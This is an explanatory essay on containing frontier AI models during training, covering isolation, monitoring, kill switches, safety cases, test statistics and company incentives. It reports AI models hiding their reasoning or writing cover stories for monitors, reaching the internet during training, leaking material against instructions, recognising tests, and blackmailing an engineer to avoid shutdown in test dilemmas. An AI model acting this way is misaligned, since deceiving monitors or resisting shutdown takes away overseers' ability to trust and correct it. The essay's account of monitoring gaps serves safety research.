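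OpenAI then reorganised its research systems and described the result on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI relies on four kinds of protection: alignment, isolation, filters that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. The most important one depends on the stage a model has reached.

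In the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It trains its frontier models offline, behind three nested barriers, and continually has teams of its strongest models look for ways through them. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically stops the job and alerts security staff.

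OpenAI gives three reasons for being stricter before release than after. The models have not finished their safety training, and researchers sometimes run them on a much larger scale than customers do (OpenAI once put 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem). Training also involves huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually.

In the next stage, employees use the model for their ordinary work, outside the isolated environment. OpenAI first tests the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor, then continues to monitor everything the model does during this use. For public release, the company adds evaluations, outside testing of its most capable models, and investigations of suspicious users. A model must pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also calls for developers to prepare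 structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

People with the authority to halt a model now have a technical system for doing so. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system connected to every research job that runs a model. The system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also stops the output if Control Room itself goes down, which is the right way to fail because an outage or an attack on the system leaves the models off. The system works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a particular program.

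An incident on 20 September suggests that the switch, at 35 seconds, was not the slowest part of the process. A model in training gained limited internet access, and the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began examining the alert three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours, according to 日本時事新聞.

One remedy is to make stopping the default. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI would halt flagged jobs unless somebody cleared them within 30 minutes. *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a stronger version, in which AI chips run only a licensed amount of computation and then need new permission. The licensing authority could turn a model off by not renewing that permission. This would work even if the people on site were confused, absent or unwilling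 to act, and it could give someone outside the company the authority to halt. At OpenAI, an internal safety group can review decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

Observation may be the part of a controlled site that becomes least reliable as models advance. Monitors rely heavily on the reasoning that models write out before they act, and OpenAI's document notes that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. But Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people monitoring them. If that becomes more common, the record will still show what a model did but will be less useful for working out what it was trying to do.

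### Why keeping a model in-house is not containment

The obvious response to a model that seems too dangerous to release is to keep it inside the company. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, and found that many employees no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some of these models had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff and outside researchers were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

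Keeping a model in-house prevents the public from misusing it, and a few thousand employees are easier to supervise than hundreds of millions of customers. But restricting who can use a model does little to limit what the model can reach. During OpenAI's staff stage, models have access to the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI treats the move to this stage as a large change in risk. A model at this stage can affect the systems that train, test and monitor its successors, which a customer's chatbot normally cannot do.

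An Anthropic spokesperson made the same point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models, and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. The AI Security Institute also sees risks emerging earlier than before, during development. A law that applies only when a company releases a model would not cover these risks.

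OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built to work alone for long periods behaved in unwanted ways after the company gave some employees access to it. Tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. In a replay of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor.

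OpenAI takes this as support for gradual deployment, and the process did work with a model of that strength, because the failures were survivable. In one of them, material became public against instructions, and outsiders used it before OpenAI withdrew it. The staff stage is partly an experiment to find what the tests missed, so a developer should not begin it with a model whose worst undiscovered behaviour could be catastrophic.

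### The record of high-containment biology laboratories

Biologists have run controlled sites for dangerous biological agents for decades. They sort their work into four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, and level 2 is for moderate hazards. Level 3 is for agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, and its laboratories draw air inwards. Level 4 is for the most dangerous agents, which often have no vaccine or treatment. Staff handle them in sealed cabinets or wear suits with their own air supply.

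An American policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would apply the same idea to AI by having government agencies set hazard levels for models and the safeguards each level requires. Companies now decide both for themselves.

The biosafety system has a mixed record. The SARS epidemic ended in July 2003, and within a year the virus had infected laboratory workers in three places. In Singapore that September, a graduate student working on West Nile virus caught it from contaminated samples. In Taiwan in December, a scientist at a level 4 laboratory caught it while cleaning up spilled waste. Neither infected anyone else. In Beijing in the spring of 2004, researchers caught the virus at an institute where staff had worked outside high containment with material they wrongly believed to be inactivated. Nine people fell ill, and one researcher's mother died.

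*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell et al., 2024) reviews journal articles and news reports of such accidents. It records 309 infected people and 51 pathogens, with eight deaths. It also counts 16 known accidental escapes from laboratories, or roughly one every 16 months. Three of the escapes involved the SARS virus.

These are minimum figures, because no worldwide system requires laboratories to report accidents. They also don't give an accident rate, since nobody knows how many hours of work produced them. About half the infections came from a single common *Salmonella* strain, so they are weak evidence about high containment. Still, in the SARS cases, expensive buildings did not prevent contaminated samples, a badly handled spill or a mistaken belief that a virus was dead. A superintelligence project would also depend on procedures,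 and its staff would probably work faster.

The Beijing outbreak stopped at nine cases partly because health authorities traced and isolated people who had been exposed. When a pathogen escapes a laboratory, hospitals and officials who have contained outbreaks before can try to stop it from spreading. Hardly anything comparable exists for an AI system that has left its developer's control.

The comparison with pathogen containment fails because a pathogen does not reason about its container. A virus can't study the ventilation system or wait for a careless shift, and it doesn't behave differently during an inspection. A sealed door that has contained a virus for ten years will probably hold tomorrow, because the virus has learned nothing in the meantime. A long record of good behaviour is weaker evidence about a model that can tell when people are testing it. Each new model is also more capable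 than the one for which its builders designed the barriers.

AI is easier to contain than a virus in some ways. A frontier model needs a large amount of specialised hardware, and its operators can record everything it does and cut the power, whereas nobody can switch off a virus inside an infected person. The operators lose most of these advantages if a copy starts running on somebody else's computers.

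### Whether any site could hold a superintelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thinks no site could keep a superintelligence under control. His 2025 essay *Control Inversion* warns in its subtitle that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". Real control, in his account, means people can understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down. He argues that if the system's aims differ from theirs, they face an opponent that is faster and better at strategy. Even if it is loyal, its work is too fast and complex for them to supervise meaningfully. He adds that competition will push companies to loosen whatever limits they start with.

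Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that engineers who can't find a flaw in their containment system shouldn't conclude that a superintelligence would fail to find one. They compare this to chess, where anyone can predict that a much stronger player will win without being able to predict the moves. They also emphasise that the builders get one attempt. The builders can learn only from systems too weak to defeat them, and they have to apply those lessons to the first system that might be strong enough.

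This argument is hard to answer if the site is to be useful. A sealed superintelligence that nobody consults might be harmless, but nobody would pay for it. Once people act on its answers, it affects the world through them. The argument is less convincing for a system only slightly more capable than its operators, who outnumber it, control its hardware and can compare its work with that of other models. It also doesn't show that the system would try to escape, which is a separate claim about alignment.

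The philosopher Tamlyn Hunt goes further in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*. Hunt expects a superintelligence to exploit any hole, so only an airtight solution would be enough, and none exists. Jan Leike, then a leader of safety research at OpenAI, replied that nothing in the real world is perfect and that solutions are either "good enough" or "not good enough". He is surely right about engineering. But he also said the standard depends on how the technology develops, so nobody can yet say what would be good enough for superintelligence.

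Another reply is to worry less about how intelligent a system is and more about what it can act on. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, supports this with a simple model of discovery. An agent tests one hypothesis at a time. With probability β, which stands for its intelligence, it picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the hypotheses are productive, the chance of a productive pick is

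β + (1 − β)r

Suppose that r is 10%. An ordinary agent with β = 0.1 picks a productive hypothesis 19% of the time, and a superintelligent one with β = 0.9 does so 91% of the time, so it is about 4.8 times as fast. This advantage grows as productive hypotheses become rarer, but it can never exceed a factor of nine (0.9 ÷ 0.1), because a test takes the same amount of time whichever agent chose it.

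Compulsory approvals shrink the speed advantage further. If a task takes the ordinary agent 90 hours and the superintelligent one 10, the second is nine times as fast. If each must also wait 40 hours for permission, the totals are 130 and 50 hours, and the superintelligent agent is only 2.6 times as fast. In Luuk's simulations of digital work, ten steps that needed authorisation cut the advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

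Much of this result follows from the assumptions. The model treats an approval as a delay, but a superintelligence might persuade the person who gives it or find a way around the requirement. Luuk also concedes that the protection is weaker in purely digital fields, where tests are fast, and recommends designs that force a system through slow physical steps. AI research is largely digital, so the approach protects least against recursive self-improvement. It is more useful for keeping a system away from laboratories, factories and weapons.

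Developers could also advance in small steps. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, they can use the previous model to help monitor the new one, and they can discover failures while those failures still do little harm. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model is a modest example. But progress doesn't always come in small steps, as the jump from GPT-4o to o1 showed. And at some point even a small step may lead from a model that cannot defeat the site's controls to one that can, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers get only one attempt.

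The remaining reply is that developers should get alignment right first, so that the site has to contain only mistakes, not a determined opponent. This would largely answer the objection about a contest, though not Aguirre's point about supervision. But developers can't examine a model's alignment until they have trained it, and OpenAI relies on isolation during training because alignment is uncertain then. So containment has to come first, even if safety eventually depends on alignment.

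Thiergart similarly believes that no specification can contain a superintelligence indefinitely, but that strong containment can provide time to find something better. On that view, a site can safely hold models up to a known strength. Its operators can study alignment on those models and stop before they train one that the site might not contain.

It is hard to measure how strong the barriers are. When OpenAI's strongest models try to break through its barriers and fail, the company learns that the barriers hold against the models it already has, but it learns less about whether they will hold against the one it is about to train. The test is also informative only if the models are really trying.

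## What the builders would have to know before they start

To be informed in the sense the claim requires, a developer must be able to tell whether its barriers will hold against its next model. Its staff would need to predict what the model will do, including when nobody is checking and when it has options that no earlier model had, and to know how far to trust that prediction. People outside the company would also have to be able to check all of this, because a team that has spent a year on a model is badly placed to find flaws in its own reasoning.

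Engineers in other dangerous industries have a standard way of setting out what they know, and AI developers have begun to borrow it.

### How a safety case works

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain has required one for every offshore oil platform since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that governments consider using safety cases to check whether AI companies comply with future rules.

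For a training run, the developer would start with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "during this run the model will not reach any computer outside the site". The developer would then break it into smaller claims (the barriers have no known holes, monitors would notice an attempt, staff could stop the job in time) and argue that together they support the original claim. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as the results of attempts to break the barriers or a log of how quickly staff answered past alerts. The developer would also list the conditions under which the argument holds, such as which tools the model can use and how many copies run at once. If someone later gave the model a new tool, the developer could not rely on the argument until someone had redone it.

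Controlled conditions are hard to specify for a superintelligence. Long (2026), a doctoral student in safety assurance, explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers first draw a boundary around the system and then specify the environment in which it will operate. An airliner, for example, has a maximum altitude and a range of permitted temperatures. A system that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks has no such limits, since the point of building it is to use it for things nobody has thought of. Its boundary is also unclear. If engineers follow the model's advice when they build the next data centre, that data centre could count as part of the system or part of its surroundings. Long argues that the established methods run into unsolved scientific problems as soon as they are applied to advanced AI.

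*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments for a model's safety into four categories. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy despite being capable of harm, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. Inability is the easiest to argue. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do so, using hacking as the example. The developer works out how an attacker might use the model, turns each route into test tasks and shows that the model fails them. This argument is becoming harder to make. By August 2026 OpenAI's models had reached the company's own "critical" threshold for hacking ability.

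The builders could not argue that a superintelligence is incapable of causing a catastrophe, and control measures probably would not be enough to prevent one. Their case for its safety would therefore have to rest on the system's own trustworthiness, or on assessments by other AI systems already shown to be trustworthy.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In guidelines for frontier training published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Aviation regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers support a figure like that with the measured failure rates of parts and with backups that fail independently,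 but a model has no comparable set of parts with measured failure rates.

OpenAI's guidelines set out a demanding procedure, according to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Before a frontier reinforcement learning run starts or continues, the training team writes a safety case covering alignment training, isolation and monitoring. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the case, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If anyone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company pauses every run that depends on that case.

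The dissenting report may be the most useful of these steps, because it gives a named person the job of proving the builders wrong. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

Alek Westover doubts that such procedures would work. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), he argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He thinks reviewers would therefore fall back on unprincipled judgments while under heavy pressure to let work continue, and companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". He also points out that a safety case for deploying one model leaves out other dangers, such as the theft of the research behind it.

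Much depends on what reviewers do when the evidence is thin. If the developer has to demonstrate safety and can't, the run should stop. Westover expects that in practice reviewers will instead look for proof of danger, find none, and approve the run. A written rule about who bears the burden of proof would help, but it wouldn't remove the pressure to approve.

### What a clean test record proves

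Suppose a model has a probability p of failing seriously on any one trial, and testers run n independent trials without a failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians take as the 95% upper bound the value of p that would make the clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
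|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 3,300 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the testers would need 4.7 million trials to bring it back to one in a million.

If each trial takes ten seconds and a thousand run at once, three million trials take a little over eight hours. But the failures that matter most may appear only when a model works alone for a long time. If each trial lasts a day, the same thousand machines need more than eight years. And a failure rate of one in a million is still high if a single failure would be catastrophic, because over a million uses it gives a 63% chance of at least one.

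The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Developers often produce large test sets by varying a smaller number of scenarios. If three million tests are variations on a thousand scenarios, and the model responds the same way to every version of a scenario, the testers have only about a thousand independent trials and a bound of 0.3%.

*What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* uses an imaginary charity to distinguish between the conclusions people draw from clean tests. The charity's AI agent handles donors' records and leaks nothing in 10,000 tests. The charity can say that it observed no leak and that the agent passed. To say that the agent won't leak anything in real use, the charity needs evidence that real use resembles the tests. To say that the agent *can't* leak anything, it needs something like a technical block on the agent's access to the records,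 which no number of tests can replace.

If a model recognises tests, its behaviour in them no longer reliably predicts its behaviour in real use. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts how the misalignment rate of Claude Sonnet 4.5 unexpectedly fell to 0% on Anthropic's existing tests. The model might have become better behaved, or it might have recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers adjusted its internal activity to suppress that recognition, some of the bad behaviour came back.

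The model may not mention its suspicion, either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that uses two copies of a model to look for unspoken beliefs. One copy turns the model's internal numbers into a written description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards accurate recovery, which encourages informative descriptions. Auditors using this tool found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. Three million clean trials on a model like this might show only that it behaves well when it suspects a test.

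### From a weaker model to a stronger one

Before they start, the builders would only have evidence from weaker systems, which can mislead them. A weak model may leave a security hole alone because it can't find it, and its record then looks the same as that of a model that found the hole and didn't exploit it. A stronger model also has more options, and nobody can observe how a model uses an ability, such as deceiving an expert, until it has that ability.

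Methods of observing models can also become less effective on newer models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A safety case that relies on reading a model's reasoning could therefore be sound for one model but not for its successor.

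There is evidence on the other side. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and giving in to users' attempts to bypass safety rules. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour and kept improving it. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and in a separate audit with longer conversations. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

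So fixes can carry over to a larger model. But a model 4.7 times larger isn't necessarily much more capable, and all ten problems already had public benchmarks. An agent can improve a score only if somebody has worked out how to measure the failure. Builders of a superintelligence would worry most about failures that no weaker model has shown.

### The bomb and the atmosphere

Physicists once had to answer a question of this kind before an irreversible test. In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered a group in Berkeley to discuss the design of an atomic bomb, and Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the air. A bomb would make the air around it extremely hot. If nitrogen nuclei then fused and released enough energy to heat the next layer of air, the reaction could spread around the world.

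Hans Bethe soon found weak assumptions in Teller's calculation, but the group took the question seriously enough that Oppenheimer traveled to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, who was in charge of that part of the project. The physicists kept working on it before the first test in July 1945. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument a year later in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602.

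They compared the rate at which fusion adds energy to the hot air with the rate at which radiation carries energy away. A fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Where they lacked measurements of the fusion reaction, they assumed values that made ignition more likely, and still found that the losses were greater at every temperature. Even so, they concluded that further work was "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

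In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported, after interviewing Compton, that he would have abandoned the bomb if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Bethe later denied that there had been any such chance, and LA-602 compares energies without giving a probability. If Compton did set that threshold, it was not obviously cautious. With about 2.3 billion people alive at the time, a risk of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

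LA-602 is an impressive model of what informed builders would know. The danger had one specific mechanism, the relevant physics was largely understood, and the man who had raised the alarm helped write the reassuring report. AI developers have no equation that relates a training method to what the resulting model will do, so they can't calculate a margin of safety by comparing a gain with a loss, as LA-602 did.

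Even good physicists with good equations make mistakes. In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the fuel as inert. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg gave this problem a formula in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They were discussing physicists' assurances that the Large Hadron Collider would not produce something that destroyed the Earth. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

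P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety case normally supplies only P(X | A), the risk if its own reasoning is right. Suppose it puts this at one in a million. Reviewers think there is a 1% chance that the reasoning contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the risk is 10%. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

or one in a thousand, which is a thousand times the figure in the safety case. Almost all of it comes from the second term. If the developer runs more tests and improves its own figure to one in a billion, the total hardly moves. If it halves the chance of a flaw, the total falls by half. This is a good reason to spend money on people who attack the argument, as OpenAI's dissenting report is meant to encourage.

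A second argument helps too, if it can fail only for different reasons. Two independent arguments, each with a 1% chance of a flaw, would both be flawed one time in 10,000, which would lower the total in the example to about one in 90,000. Arguments about AI are rarely that independent. For example, a model that hid its abilities could invalidate both the tests of its alignment and the tests of its barriers.

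The formula's weakness is that the 1% and the 10% are guesses, and someone could choose guesses that forbid almost anything. Physicists had a strong reply in the collider's case, because cosmic rays have produced collisions more energetic than the collider's for billions of years without destroying the Earth, the Sun or other stars. That record would be reassuring even if the theoretical arguments were flawed. No comparable record exists for superintelligence, so its builders have much less to rely on if their own reasoning is wrong.

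### What developers know about alignment

If a safety case for superintelligence has to rest on trustworthiness, builders need to know how to train a system to be trustworthy. The evidence from 2026 on how to do this is mixed, and much of it comes from one company.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied a failure from the previous year, in which models in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. This had surprisingly little effect, lowering the rate of bad behaviour on three such tests from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

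The researchers then trained the model on conversations quite unlike the tests, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This matched the earlier improvement with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a broader behavioural audit. In another experiment, they trained the model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These gains persisted through later reinforcement learning.

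Less encouragingly, training on the test itself improved the scores without improving the results of separate audits, so it made misalignment harder to detect and did little to reduce it. Only two released models had this training, and one was Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model with the suspicious 0%. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

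Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, give another reason not to judge a model's values by the examples used to train it. They trained models on documents discussing a specification of how a model should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models came away with different values depending on the specification. This is useful to developers, but it also means that two models can draw different lessons from the same good examples.

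In December Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from May. Some training carries over very well, but Kutasov and colleagues learned which kinds do by testing them, and several of the results surprised them. A builder who has to run the experiment to find out cannot yet predict what a new model will do.

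Scale also matters. A misbehaviour rate of 1% on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour is a real achievement, and it doesn't measure the rate in ordinary use. But it is 10,000 times one in a million. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considered most current models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. The evidence since then fits both views.

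### How outsiders find out what insiders know

Most of this research is public because developers chose to publish it. A safety case would also rely on things they don't publish, such as the abilities of unreleased models and the number of alerts that nobody followed up. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access like an employee's. Such an evaluator can learn this unpublished information by reading internal reports, analysing raw data and asking staff what they think the data mean.

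METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are the best example so far. Anthropic could remove confidential material from what METR published, but METR could disclose that this had happened and whether any finding depended on the missing evidence, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. According to Brinsa, METR had also read the private version of Anthropic's risk report, so it could suggest that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording about the speed-up from AI.

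METR also found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to put it together. So even if insiders shared everything they know, that might not settle how fast AI is accelerating research.

Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to its internal risk teams', to verify safety practices and report incidents. Using several organisations would make it harder for a company to rely on one friendly assessor. The evaluators would still be there at the company's invitation unless a law gave them a right to enter.

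Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that an outsider who reads the results of a safety test can't confirm that the tested system is the one in use, or that the transcript is complete. Software makers can publish a hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, the hash changes. An AI developer could publish a hash of the model it tested, but someone would still have to verify that the developer was running that model.

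Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI until the company dismissed them. Wang had co-led its work on safety cases, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact during an investigation of an incident at the company. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue that safety staff see risks first and need close contact with outside experts to work out what to do about them. They believe their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. That is their side of a dispute, but such fear would damage any system of outside checks, because evaluators with access to a company's files may still not know which ones to open.

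### "Broad scientific consensus" as a test

The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* demands a scientific consensus, which would guard against one team's overconfidence, but somebody would have to decide whose opinion counts. Employees of the leading developers have seen the most evidence but also have the most to gain. University researchers are more independent but haven't seen the unreleased models. A panel would also need specialists in security and in other hazardous industries, since an expert on training neural networks may know little about how organisations fail.

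The answer could depend on which experts are chosen. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to share some subgoals, such as staying switched on. Those least familiar with such ideas were the least worried. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read about them.

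Surveys of AI researchers show no consensus on safety, on any reasonable definition. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. If consensus required nine in ten researchers to put that risk below 1%, these answers would fall well short, since at most 62% put it below 10%. The survey is three years old and answers may have moved in either direction, but they would have to move a long way to meet that standard.

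A survey is also poorly suited to this purpose because it mostly collects impressions. It would be better to have a standing panel that reads an actual safety case, hears the dissent, and reports how many members accept the case and why the others don't.

Critics say the test can never be met. Dean Ball argued that nobody can gather the evidence without doing the research that the prohibition would stop. Some experts will also object to anything. The word "will" is another problem. Scientists might agree that a method is safe if people follow it, but whether a company will follow it in the last month of a race is hardly a scientific question.

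The last complaint is the weakest, because a broad consensus doesn't have to be unanimous. Physicists reached one about the collider, and LA-602 shows that it is possible to reassure careful people about something that has never happened before. Physicists could give that reassurance because they understood the mechanism. If nobody ever understands AI systems that well, the test does amount to a permanent ban, but its supporters could reasonably reply that nobody should build a superintelligence without that understanding.

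Ball's objection is harder to dismiss, but experts could seek agreement on one model at a time instead of on superintelligence as a whole. Before each run, the developer would write down what it expected the new model to do, and a panel would later compare the prediction with the result. Over time, these comparisons would show how reliable the builders' knowledge is, which no single safety case can do. But it would take many models to give much assurance. After twenty in a row without a bad surprise, experts could say with 95% confidence only that the chance of one in the next model was below about 14%, even if that model were no stranger than the others.

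## Whether the builders have reason to be careful

A developer can know that its safety case is weak and start the training run anyway. Careful people are less likely to do so, but they too work for companies with rivals, investors and bills to pay. Requiring thoughtful builders therefore has to cover authority and incentives as well as character. Someone must be able to order a stop and be willing to accept the losses, and the order must stand even when others want it reversed.

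In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but could not make the decision last a week. The board announced on 17 November that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Staff revolted, investors applied pressure, and four days later Altman had his job back, as *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about AI safety, so the reversal did not override a safety decision.

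### What stopping would cost

Some of the burdens of being careful are routine. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

A long halt would cost far more. OpenAI's revenue grew by 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but its operating loss grew to $12.3 billion and some shareholders were disappointed, according to a Chinese news report by 刘 (2026), *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. At that rate the company loses about $1.9 billion every two weeks, and it would still have to pay most of its bills while its research was halted. It would lose more if customers moved to a rival during the halt.

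Anthropic has made even larger commitments. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the company's filing before it went public disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts its total commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after 30 September. Anthropic owes that money, about $190 million a day, whether or not it is training a model.

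These debts would not force Anthropic to keep training. It expected to retain about $117 billion from its November share sales, enough to cover payments at that rate for more than a year and a half. The pressure comes more from investors' expectations. Some investors wanted Dario Amodei to talk less about catastrophe, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads the filing as presenting recursive self-improvement as the core business plan, without which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals. A company that has told shareholders this would find it awkward to stop before recursive self-improvement.

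The founders also have a personal stake. Each of the seven holds about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Each holding was worth about $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. This weakens the motive but doesn't remove it, because a lower share price would also leave them less to give.

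A company bears all the losses from delaying its model, but if the model causes a disaster, most of the harm falls on people who own no shares in the company. Lawsuits give the company more reason to prevent ordinary accidents, because victims can make it pay. They do much less to deter a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth.

### The Race to the Top

Amodei thinks a careful company can use commercial pressure for good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he assumes that the probability of harm from AI depends on how people build it. If several groups can build powerful AI, a group that does it well can reduce the total risk, provided the others copy its methods. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and distinguishes it from hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

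Amodei's best example of how companies come to copy a responsible practice is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of such a practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says that after a few of these conversations the other companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Published safety research also spreads, since rivals can use it without paying.

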